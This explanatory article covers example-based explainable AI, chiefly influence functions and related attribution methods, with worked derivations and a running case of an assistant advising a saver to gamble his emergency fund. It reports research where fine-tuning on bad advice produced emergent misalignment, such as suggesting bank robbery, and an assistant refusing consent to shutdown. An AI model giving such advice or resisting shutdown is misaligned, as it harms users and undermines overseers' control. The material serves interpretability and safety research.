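# Explaining AI behavior with real examples or synthesized ones

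## What it means to explain a model by showing examples

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the behavior of AI models understandable to people. Many of its methods produce scores, rules or diagrams of a model's inner workings. Example-based explanation instead shows people a concrete case that bears on what the model did, such as a document, an image, a question or a past conversation. Some examples are retrieved from existing material, such as the model's training data or records of its use. Others are synthesized by editing an existing input, or having a computer invent one, to see how the model responds. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) draws this distinction between "natural" and generated examples. It covers only natural ones, on the grounds that generated images and other complex data are often implausible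 and that examples must be realistic for people to interpret them.

One case shows why the choice matters. A user tells an AI assistant that he has a small emergency fund and asks whether to do anything with it or leave it in a savings account. He adds, "I'm willing to take significant risks for potentially higher returns." The assistant advises him to put the whole fund into a volatile asset and borrow money to buy more, and an investigator has to find out why it gave that advice.

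She could receive four kinds of example, of which only the last is synthesized. The developer could give her the training documents that taught the assistant to answer this way, perhaps a few dozen sample answers that urge savers to speculate. She could get a stored case that the model treats as similar, say an older question about staking a house deposit on a single share. She could see earlier conversations from the company's logs in which the assistant gave other savers the same advice. Or a colleague could show her an edited prompt that leaves out the sentence about risk, along with the assistant's reply that the money should stay where it is.

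The question comes from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), in which Africa and Mani deliberately trained models to misbehave so that they could study the misbehavior under controlled conditions. Their financial dataset has 6,000 questions, each with and without a sentence that invites risk. Both versions are paired with risky answers, such as advice to invest emergency funds in volatile assets. A model trained on all of these pairs might therefore give the same bad advice when the sentence inviting risk is deleted, so the effect of the colleague's edit is only a conjecture until somebody runs the model on the edited prompt.

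### Training, activations and misalignment

A language model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. The developer runs the model on an example and computes a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from what the example calls for. The gradient gives, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly, and the training program moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write the loss on a training example z as L(z, θ), where θ is all the parameters together. Training on n examples then means searching for the θ that minimizes the average loss, (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). The finished model keeps no list of its examples. Each example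 changed the weights slightly, and these changes are mixed together, so it takes work to trace an answer back to a document.

The model's weights stay fixed when someone uses it. As the network processes a prompt, it computes a long series of intermediate values, called activations, that lead to the answer. If two prompts produce nearly the same activations, the model is processing them in nearly the same way, even if a person would see little resemblance between them. Comparing activations is therefore one way to look for the investigator's stored case.

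Language models usually go through several kinds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. These differences affect whether anyone can find a training example that caused a behavior. The data for supervised fine-tuning may include a document with the dangerous advice in it, while reinforcement learning may leave only the model's own complete attempts, called rollouts, and their scores.

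Misalignment, loosely, is a gap between what a model does and what its developers or users want. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) define it more narrowly as malicious intent to harm or control humans, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. A poor savings tip might be only a mistake under that definition, but it is alarming because malicious behavior tends to come with it. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in one domain at a time, including personal finance, and the models began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained only on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement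 learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers about health, law and cars.

How far misalignment spreads beyond the fine-tuning topic depends on the training setup. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice gave misaligned answers 34.5% of the time on prompts outside finance. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), ordinary chat made up half of the fine-tuning data. One model trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 18% of the time, and five other combinations of model and bad advice showed almost no spread. Such percentages also depend on the judge, usually another language model, and on the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. Africa and Mani count a coherent answer as misaligned when GPT-4o rates its alignment below 30 out of 100.

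### Two questions in one "why"

The assistant's answer is a function f(x, θ) of the prompt x and the weights θ, which come from training on a dataset D. An investigator could change D, retrain the model and give the new model the same prompt, which would show her how the assistant came to be the way it is. Or she could keep the weights fixed and change x, which would show her what in this particular message triggered the answer.

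Koh and Liang separated these questions when they observed that earlier work explained how a fixed model reaches its predictions but not where the model came from. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, add a third question, about the neurons and layers inside the model. They argue that the methods for answering all three share techniques, such as removing something and measuring the effect, and differ mainly in what they vary.

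The same answer can have both a cause in the training data and a trigger in the prompt, and the two need not look alike. In the bank-robbery case, the cause in training is a set of documents about car maintenance, but nothing in the prompt mentions a car, so an investigator could not find those documents by editing the prompt. The remedies also differ. If a batch of documents taught the assistant to recommend gambling with savings, the developer can remove them and retrain. If one sentence about risk triggers the advice, the developer can test similar sentences and train the model to handle them, without learning where the habit came from.

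Stored cases and past conversations don't fit either question exactly, but an investigator can use them to form a guess about either cause. They show what the model groups this request with and how often it has behaved this way before. An exception is the prototype network, which compares its input with learned cases tied to real training examples, so the stored case takes part in the decision.

The word "counterfactual" is used for both a changed input and a changed training set, which obscures the distinction. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) use it for a changed input, as when a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have granted the loan if the income had been £45,000. Koh and Liang use it for a changed training set, and ask what the model would predict if it had never been trained on a certain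 example. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) follows them, and *Datamodels* (2022) defines a "data counterfactual" as the effect on a model's output of removing a set of training examples. It is safer to call the first a "counterfactual input" and the second a "changed training set".

### What makes one explanation better than another

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what really produced the behavior. For training documents, the retraining test checks this directly but takes a lot of compute, because it involves removing the documents, training the model again and seeing whether the behavior changes. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this for emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They used training data attribution, the general name for methods that score training examples by how much they contributed to a behavior. (The best known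 are influence functions, formulas that estimate the effect of an example without retraining.) They then filtered the data by score and retrained twelve times for each filter, with different random seeds and orderings. Checking an edited prompt takes far less compute, since it only requires running the model on that prompt. But that check establishes only that this edit changes this answer, not whether the model responds to talk of risk in general or to some accident of the wording.

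An explanation can pass such a check and still mislead, because somebody chose it. Manipulability is how easily someone can change the explanation without changing the model's behavior. Wachter and colleagues point out that a single decision usually has many counterfactuals. If several edited prompts would each lead to sound advice, a company that wanted to blame the customer could show the one that deletes the customer's remark about risk. Companies often raise a different problem, that people who understand a system will game its decisions. A customer who does that uses an accurate explanation to change the outcome.

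How useful an explanation is depends on who reads it. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, quote the aim of a research program at DARPA, the US defense research agency: explainable systems should "convey an understanding of how they will behave in the future". By that standard, the investigator should be able to use her examples to predict what the assistant will tell the next saver. Wachter and colleagues want an explanation to help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it or get a different one next time. The edited prompt might be enough for the saver, since it shows him what to leave out of his question, but it would hardly be enough for the investigator, because the next customer may phrase the question differently.

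The remaining standard is usefulness for catching misalignment, which a true explanation can still fail to meet. *Activation Oracles* tests language models that interpret another model's activations. In one test, an auditor had to work out what was wrong with models fine-tuned on bad advice. Identifying roughly the topic of the fine-tuning, or noticing that the model gave advice in a strange way, earned two points out of five. An answer like "something to do with finance" is correct but doesn't tell anyone that the assistant is dangerous. The investigator in the running case also has the advantage of having already seen a bad answer. Much of the misbehavior that worries developers is of kinds nobody has yet observed, so a method that requires a known bad answer can't be used to investigate it.

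### Who can use which examples

Where an investigator works may determine which examples she can use, before any of these standards applies. To find the training documents responsible for a behavior, she needs the training data, and most attribution methods also require gradients, which she can't compute without the weights. For commercial models, usually only the developer has both the data and the weights. Paulo and colleagues could do this work outside the developer because they fine-tuned openly available models themselves, on bad-advice data that OpenAI had published. Finding a similar stored case by comparing activations also requires the weights. Past conversations are held by whoever runs the service, though each user has their own.

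Counterfactual inputs require much less access to the model. Anyone who can send the assistant a prompt can delete a sentence from it and send it again, although some search methods work better with gradients. One of Wachter and colleagues' main arguments for counterfactual explanations is that they reveal little about how a system works, which companies resist disclosing, partly to protect trade secrets.

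Even a developer with full access may hesitate to show real examples to others, since the emergency-fund question, for instance, might have come from an identifiable customer. Allana and colleagues warn that explanations made of real data points can breach privacy, and they review attacks in which researchers used a system's explanations to reconstruct its entire training set. Synthesized inputs avoid showing anybody's record, but they do not remove the risk, since an attacker can also learn from a counterfactual what to change to get a different decision.

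### Counterfactuals that nobody invented

The line between real and synthesized examples isn't always sharp. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write both the questions and the wrong answers in their fine-tuning data. If an investigator traced a model's misbehavior to one of those answers, the example she retrieved would be real for her purpose, even though a machine wrote it, because the model trained on it.

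A counterfactual example can be real or synthesized. The design framework *EUCA* (2021) defines it as an example whose features resemble those of the case in question but for which the model makes a different prediction. One can find a real counterfactual by searching a collection of real cases for the most similar case that got a different prediction, which researchers call the nearest unlike neighbor.

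*Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them* (Keane and Smyth, 2020) illustrates the idea with an app that predicts whether a drinker is over the legal limit for driving. The app predicts that an 80-kilogram man who drank six units of alcohol in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit. The best real counterfactual is a man who was under the limit and differs only in having taken an hour and a half to drink the same amount. A woman who drank slightly more over three hours after a full meal was also under the limit, but she is a worse counterfactual because she differs from the first man in four ways, and nobody can tell which of them mattered.

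A retrieved counterfactual cannot be absurd, because it happened, but good ones are scarce. Keane and Smyth called a counterfactual good if it differed from the original case in at most two features, then compared cases with opposite outcomes across 20 standard datasets. In nearly every dataset, fewer than 1% of the pairs qualified, and most pairs differed in more than five features. Treating values within 1% of each other as equal helped only somewhat.

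Keane and Smyth's remedy combines real and synthesized examples. To explain a new case, the program finds a similar old case that has a good real counterfactual and identifies the one or two features that differ between them. It copies those features' values from the counterfactual into the new case, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs the model on the result. If the decision does not flip, the program tries values from other real cases until it does or the candidates run out. On five datasets, the share of cases with a good counterfactual rose from about 11% to just over 40% with the copying step alone, and to just under 94% with the further tries. Keane and Smyth did not test the results on people. Each finished example describes someone who never existed, but all its values come from real cases. A follow-up, *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021), calls the original real counterfactuals "native"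 and treats them as templates for new ones.

Free text makes the search harder still. The investigator could look through the logs for a saver who asked almost the same question and got sound advice, but two customers seldom write messages that differ by a single sentence. If she did find such a pair in a training set, she would also have to run the assistant on both questions, because the model may not give the answers recorded there. Africa and Mani's data contain such pairs because somebody wrote the questions to differ by one sentence, and the recorded answer is risky in both cases.

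## The case for tracing behavior to the training data that caused it

People who favor tracing behavior to training data reason that a model's weights come from its data, so the data is both the cause of a behavior and the place to fix it. If the developer removes the documents behind the bad savings advice and retrains, the new assistant should do what editing one prompt can't achieve and stop giving that advice to anyone, however they phrase the question.

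Koh and Liang illustrated the idea with a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their data included 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, which left 3 returns among 4 children, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. The model's weights did little to reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang scored the training patients by their influence on one wrong prediction, each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

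They also showed that altering a single training example can change a model's prediction. They took an image classifier that distinguished dogs from fish and retrained its last layer on 1,800 images, one of which they had altered too slightly for a person to notice. For 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, they found an alteration to one training image that flipped the prediction. When they altered ten training images per test image, they could flip all but one of the 591 predictions.

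*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) focuses less on repair than on what kind of process produces an answer. A model that begs a user not to shut it down might be splicing together passages it has read, or it might be drawing on a detailed model of the world. These have very different implications for safety, and the answer alone doesn't distinguish them. Splicing is more likely if the most influential training passages are near copies of the answer.

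EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, builds open tools for tracing behavior to training data. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as finding the causal effect of each training item on a behavior. According to the paper, shared words or meaning usually don't predict this effect, so an investigator can't find the responsible documents just by looking for ones that resemble the model's answer.

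### From one example to a formula

Running the retraining test separately for each of a million documents would take too much computation. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, replace the retraining with a derivative. They calculate how the finished model would shift if an example had slightly more weight in training.

Write R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples, and θ̂ for the weights that minimize it. At a minimum the slope is zero, so ∇R(θ̂) = 0. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. Training would then minimize R(θ) + ε L(z, θ), and the best weights would move from θ̂ to some nearby point θ̂ + Δ. The slope of the new objective must be zero there:

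∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

When Δ is small, the slope of R at the new point is roughly its slope at the old point plus HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the rate at which the slope changes as the weights change. The old slope was zero, so only HΔ remains. In the other term, moving from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ changes the gradient slightly, but ε multiplies that change, and the product of two small numbers is small enough to ignore. This leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, and therefore

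Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The loss on a test example changes by its own gradient times this move. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the test loss:

influence = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Every example starts with weight 1/n, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n, and multiplying the influence by −1/n predicts the effect of the removal. A negative influence means that extra weight on z would lower the test loss, so z helped the model with that test example. Any other quantity that has a gradient can replace the test loss. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of a given answer, which for the savings assistant would be the advice to borrow and buy.

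The gradient gives the steepness of the loss in each direction, and the Hessian gives the curvature, which is how fast that steepness changes. The average loss can be pictured as a valley with the trained model at the bottom. Extra weight on one example pushes the model sideways. The model moves only a little if the valley curves up sharply in that direction, because the rising loss on other examples soon cancels the push, but it moves a long way if the floor is nearly flat. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the push by the curvature in each direction. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. An example therefore has a large influence when it pushes in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrains, as with the four children among 20,000 patients.

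### A case small enough to check by hand

For example, a model with a single weight θ could be trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with loss L(z, θ) = ½(z − θ)². The average loss is smallest when θ is the mean, 4. On a test point of 2, the loss is then ½(2 − 4)² = 2. Without the 10, the mean is 2 and the test loss is 0, so removing the 10 lowers both the weight and the test loss by 2.

The gradient of the loss is θ − z. At θ = 4, the gradient is −6 for the training example 10 and 2 for the test point. It rises by 1 for every unit increase in θ, whatever z is, so H = 1. Extra weight on the 10 therefore moves θ at a rate of −(−6)/1 = 6 per unit of ε. Removing the 10 means ε = −1/4, so the formula predicts that θ will move by −1.5. Multiplying this by the test gradient gives the predicted change in test loss, 2 × (−1.5) = −3.

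The formula gets the direction right but the sizes wrong. Its predicted loss change of −3 is impossible, because a squared error of 2 can't fall below zero. The predicted move is too small because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, and removing the 10 leaves only 3/4 of that curvature. Dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives −2, the true move. The predicted loss change has a further error, because the formula treats the test loss as a straight line with slope 2, whereas the real slope falls to zero as θ approaches 2. A straight line combined with the true move would have given −4. The two errors partly cancel, giving −3.

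Both errors shrink as the dataset grows. If each of the four numbers appears 100 times and only one of the 10s is removed, the formula predicts that the weight will change by −0.0150, and the true change is −0.01504. The predicted change in loss is −0.0300, and the true change is −0.02996. The errors are smaller because a single example now contributes only 1/400 of the curvature, and the weight moves too little to change the slope of the test loss much.

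This is reassuring for anyone who wants to delete one document out of millions, but an investigator usually wants to delete a batch. Adding up the predictions for all one hundred 10s gives −1.5 again, while the true change is −2. Koh and Liang's method depends on the model not changing much, and they left open how to handle such large changes. Statisticians have had a partial correction for decades. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gives a version for logistic regression, a simple classifier, that divides each score by one minus the example's own share of the curvature. In the worked case, that is the division by 3/4.

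The example also shows that the formula tends to rank outliers first. Each training number's score is its distance from 4, multiplied by a test gradient that is the same for all of them, so the 10 has the largest influence on every test point whose loss depends on θ. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) found the same tendency in larger models, where the top-ranked examples are often outliers or mislabeled and the same few keep recurring. The five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images came from a pool of only 4,869. When each score was divided by the size of the example's effect on the whole model, the pool grew to about 26,400 images, which were more typical.

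Whether outliers should rank highest depends on the purpose of the ranking. Koh and Liang flipped the labels on a tenth of the emails in a spam filter's training set, then simulated a person checking the emails in order of their influence. The simulated person repaired the data with fewer checks this way than by starting with the emails on which the model had the highest loss. But the customer who lost his emergency fund would learn little from the same few outliers that the developer shows to everyone else who complains.

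### What changes in a deep network

The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training reached its single lowest point. Developers usually stop training a neural network before it gets there, and many different settings of the weights may fit the data equally well. The loss is then completely flat in some directions, where the formula divides by a curvature of zero. In other directions the loss curves downward, and the formula can give a result in the wrong direction.

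Researchers fix this by adding a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which they call damping, and by replacing the Hessian with a simplified version that never curves downward. This makes the calculation work but somewhat changes what it estimates. Grosse and colleagues explain that it now estimates what would happen if one started from the finished model and adjusted it to fit one example better, while keeping its weights and its outputs on other data close to where they were. That may differ from what would have happened if the example had been included in, or left out of, training from the start. In particular, they expect the method to miss events in which many weights reorganize together, such as the formation of a new circuit.

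The question of how a model would behave without a particular training example may not have a stable answer. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the effect of removing one example is highly sensitive to chance in retraining, such as the order of the data. A developer who deletes a document and retrains the model might see a difference that has nothing to do with the document.

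The Hessian's size is also a problem. It has one entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with a billion weights it has 10¹⁸ entries. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by estimating the product of its inverse with the test gradient in a series of small steps. They then compared the result with each training gradient. For a large model, the estimate can take thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the work starts over for each new question.

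### Cheaper versions and what they give up

The simplest way to save compute is to leave the Hessian out. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed TracIn, a method that uses the effects of single training steps instead. A step on example z moves the weights by −η ∇L(z, θ), where η is the step size, so the test loss falls by about η times the product of the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, training on z lowers the test loss. In the worked case, the gradients at θ = 4 are 2 and −6, so training on the 10 raises it. With η = 0.01, one step moves θ to 4.06 and the test loss from 2 to about 2.12. TracIn adds up these products over the course of training, though in practice it uses only a handful of saved copies of the model, called checkpoints.

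TracIn measures how much an example contributed to the fall in loss during training, not how the model would differ without it. Garima and colleagues think this is the better measure when the data contain duplicates. Deleting one of several copies may change nothing, so each copy appears to have no influence even if together they taught the model the behavior.

Without the Hessian, however, the method ignores how the other examples counteract a push. On a model with 810 million parameters, Grosse and colleagues tried a version that compares gradients only at the end of training. The top passages had no noticeable relationship to the question, whereas those found with an approximate Hessian clearly shared words with it. Using only a few checkpoints also loses some accuracy, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Garima and colleagues trained an image classifier on partly mislabeled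 data. They found more of the mislabeled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more of the mislabeled trucks with a later one, so an investigator who kept only one of these checkpoints would have found a skewed sample of the errors.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), the method that Grosse and colleagues used, keeps the curvature in compressed form. It ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient combines the layer's inputs with the error signals coming back from its outputs, and EK-FAC treats these as statistically independent. The layer's part of the Hessian then splits into two small tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a curvature table with a trillion entries, but the two small tables have only a million entries each. The eigenvalue correction then measures the actual curvature along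 each direction these tables pick out. This work is done once per model, and each new question then takes little compute.

Besides the interactions between layers, Grosse and colleagues left out the attention weights, which move information from one word to another. They computed influence only through the layers that process each word separately. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that this omission lowered a measure of accuracy from 0.612 to 0.523 in a very small language model.

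EK-FAC also doesn't reduce the other large computation, which is calculating a gradient for every candidate document. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining itself. Grosse and colleagues sometimes used a keyword search to select 10,000 passages, but this excludes cases where a model has learned from text that shares no words with its answer. For most of their results, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages and tested many questions at once to share the computation. That was still a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed some passages more influential than the ones they report.

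TRAK and TrackStar reduce this computation by shrinking the gradients. A random projection turns a gradient with billions of entries into a much shorter list of numbers, while keeping similar gradients roughly similar. In TRAK, Park and colleagues treat the network as if it were a linear classifier with these short lists as its inputs, apply the known formula for such classifiers, and combine the results from a handful of trained models. On an image task and a text task, TRAK predicted the effect of changing the training set about as well as datamodels, which require training thousands of models, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster.

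Projection loses detail, and losing too much ruins the ranking. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that if gradients are compressed into too few numbers, even an example's influence on the model's output for that same example may not be distinguishable from its influence on the output for an unrelated one. TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, and it rescales each gradient to the same length to keep outliers from dominating. Quirke and colleagues recommend TrackStar for the largest datasets because a developer can store the compressed gradients on disk and search them for any later question.

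MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025, instead follows the training run itself. It saves enough information during training to reconstruct each step, then works backward from the test loss through every step to find how the loss depends on the weight of each training example. This gives an exact derivative for that run without approximating a Hessian or requiring training to have reached a minimum. When Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and compared predictions with 400 retrained models, the rank correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. SOURCE, a compromise that divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature as constant within each, reached 0.39.

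MAGIC requires control of the training run, and the developers of most open models release only the final weights, so outsiders can use it on their own fine-tuning but not on the pretraining. It also takes a lot of computation when there are many questions to answer. Although MAGIC computes an exact derivative, it can still mispredict the effect of a large change. In the worked case it would predict a move of −1.5 and a loss change of −3, as the formula does, because the error there comes from extrapolating from a small change to a large one. Quirke and colleagues advise people to use the method closest to MAGIC that their resources allow.

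All of these methods require a quantity that has a gradient, and the probability of one particular answer is often too narrow because the investigator wants to know why the assistant recommends gambling in any wording. Quirke and colleagues suggest having the model answer the prompt several times and asking another language model, the judge, to score how strongly each answer shows the behavior. A formula borrowed from reinforcement learning uses these scores to weight each answer's gradient, and the combined gradient represents the behavior as a whole. EleutherAI researchers have used this approach to trace emergent misalignment to its training data.

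### What Anthropic found in 2023

Before Grosse and colleagues' study, researchers had applied influence functions only to models with up to about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. These models are old now, but the study still gives the fullest picture of what the method finds in a pretraining corpus, and its findings changed clearly with model size.

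One test case was an assistant that refuses to consent to being shut down and says it wants to "continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, the most influential training passages had little in common with this answer except strings of words. One was a report on Israeli coalition politics, in which a government had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, seems lonely and is sorry that the crew can't stay. Another described a man close to dying of thirst in the desert. Both passages share few words with the assistant's answer, but they also concern a wish to go on living.

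The same thing happened with a math problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. For the smallest model, Grosse and colleagues skipped five influential passages that merely repeated words such as "add", and instead show one from a legal dispute over the clips on an elevator cable. For the largest model, a high-ranking passage contained a calculation of the average number of friends in a group of four girls. Grosse and colleagues also translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages that most influenced the original had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with each larger model. This suggests that larger models learn something more general than wording.

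No single passage accounted for an answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages contributed between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. An influence of 1 would mean that one more copy of a passage multiplies the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted eight questions for the largest model, and none had a passage that strong. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) concludes that the model does not appear to be reciting individual training examples. Grosse and colleagues also tested famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address, to check that the method could detect recitation, and it ranked the exact text first each time.

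If thousands of passages each contribute a little to a behavior, developers will hardly change it by deleting the ten most influential. Those ten are more useful as clues to what the model learned. Fixing a behavior by removing data is more promising in fine-tuning, where the dataset is smaller and a batch of bad documents can make up much of it.

Several answers in which the assistant played a hostile AI traced back to articles about the dangers of AI. Grosse and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was imitating what it had read rather than planning. They called the evidence weak, since a general ability to plan might come from many examples, none of which would rank near the top. They also left out passages whose influence came from just a few words, because these often looked irrelevant and nobody knew whether they were errors or real effects. The examples in the main text therefore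 look more sensible than the raw rankings would.

The most surprising result was that a training sentence's influence depended on its word order. Grosse and colleagues invented the sentence "The first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and measured how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Rewordings helped as long as the name came last, but those that put the name first helped no more than the name alone, as if the model had learned nothing about who held the office. However, influence functions describe small adjustments to a finished model, so a model might still learn the fact from reversed sentences over a full training run.

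This all concerns pretraining. The answers came from a fine-tuned assistant, but Grosse and colleagues traced them in smaller models that had only been pretrained. The passages help explain how a model became able to give such an answer, but not why the assistant gave it rather than another. Tracing the savings advice this way might lead to the investment forums where the model learned the idea of borrowing to buy more. The documents that made it recommend this to a man with a small emergency fund would more likely be in the fine-tuning data.

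### Facts, procedures and matching text

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to test whether models reason by recalling answers. They compared factual questions with simple math problems in models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. For the math problems, the influential documents often demonstrated a procedure, such as a formula or code for that type of problem, and the same documents tended to matter for other problems of that type. Documents containing the answer mattered more for the factual questions than for the math problems. If that is right, deleting every document that states the answer to a math problem would have little effect on a model's ability to solve it.

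According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Ruis and colleagues looked at the 500 most influential documents for each factual question and found documents supporting the fact for only 30% to 55% of the questions. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was worse than keyword search at retrieving documents that state a given fact. The influence scores might be inaccurate, but a document can also state a fact and have almost no influence on the model, because the model may have learned that fact from a thousand documents.

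Text matching avoids the difficulty by making no claim about causes. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open OLMo models, finds stretches of a model's response that appear word for word in its training data and shows the user the documents that contain them. It needs no gradients, and anyone can check a match by reading it. Text matching is a good way to find the source of a quotation or see whether the model has copied something.

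OLMoTrace wouldn't have helped with the model that suggested robbing a bank after training on wrong advice about car maintenance. A search for matching text would look for documents about bank robbery, but the cause was the car maintenance advice. A match also doesn't show that the document affected the model's behavior. If the savings assistant had copied a sentence from a broker's advertisement, the investigator could use OLMoTrace to find the advertisement, but the assistant might have given the same advice in other words even if the developer had removed the advertisement from the training data.

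## The case for showing similar real cases: prototypes, neighbors and past episodes

An explanation can also point to a real case that the model treats as similar, without claiming that the model learned its behavior from that case. For the savings assistant, this could be the older question about staking a house deposit on a single share. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) describes the principle behind such explanations, which is that similar cases should get similar treatment unless the new one differs significantly.

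Common-law courts, such as those in England and the United States, justify many of their decisions this way, and lawyers there cite past cases both for and against their side. *The Bayesian Case Model* (2015) cites studies of skilled decision makers in the fire service, who also match a new situation to typical cases in which they know what usually works. An explanation based on a similar case is easy to follow, since a saver who can't make sense of a list of weights can still read an old question and its answer. He can also dispute it. A court may decline to follow a precedent if it finds a relevant difference (lawyers call this distinguishing the case), and the saver could likewise object that the man with the house deposit had other savings to live on.

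No two cases are identical, so somebody has to decide which similarities matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of a person who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable, but the decision could be a precedent about drinks, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Lawyers use the court's reasoning to choose between these readings. When a model retrieves the house-deposit question, no reasoning comes with it, and the model may have matched the two questions because both users invite risk or only because both mention savings. *The Bayesian Case Model* deals with this by pairing each typical case with the features that matter for the comparison, but many methods return only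 the case.

Saying that a model treats two cases alike is also a weaker claim than saying that one caused its answer to the other. If the developer deleted the house-deposit question and retrained the model, the assistant might still give the same bad advice, even though the model does treat the two questions alike. The similar case may not come from the training data at all. In a common-law court, a precedent helps to produce the later result, because judges must often follow it even if they think it was wrong. With most AI models, somebody looks for a similar case only after the model has answered. Prototype networks are an exception, because they produce their answers by comparing the input with stored cases.

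### How a prototype network decides

The best-known prototype network is ProtoPNet, an image classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and trained to recognize 200 species of birds. A convolutional network, the standard kind of image model at the time, first turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. Each vector is a list of 128 to 512 numbers that describes one patch of the picture. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for every species, which are vectors of the same length, and measures the distance d from each prototype to each patch. It converts the distance into a similarity:

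similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when a patch and a prototype coincide. As the distance grows, the similarity falls toward zero. For each prototype, the network keeps only the best match among the 49 patches, so a wing counts wherever it appears in the picture. To score each species, the last layer multiplies each prototype's similarity by a weight and adds up the results. The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

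For example, the vectors could have only two numbers each, with ε = 0.0001. A photograph has two patches, (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). One prototype, (0.8, 0.2), represents the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and another, (0.4, 0.2), the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The first patch is closer to both prototypes. Its squared distance is 0.1² = 0.01 from the clay-colored prototype and 0.5² = 0.25 from the Brewer's prototype. With natural logarithms, the similarities are log(1.01/0.0101) = log 100 ≈ 4.61 and log(1.25/0.2501) ≈ 1.61. If each prototype counts only toward its own species, with a weight of 1, the similarities are also the species' scores. Softmax raises e to each score, which gives 100 and 5, and divides by the sum, so the probability of a clay-colored sparrow is 100/105, or about 95%. In a real photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, Chen and colleagues report similarities of 3.95 and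 1.45 for the two heads.

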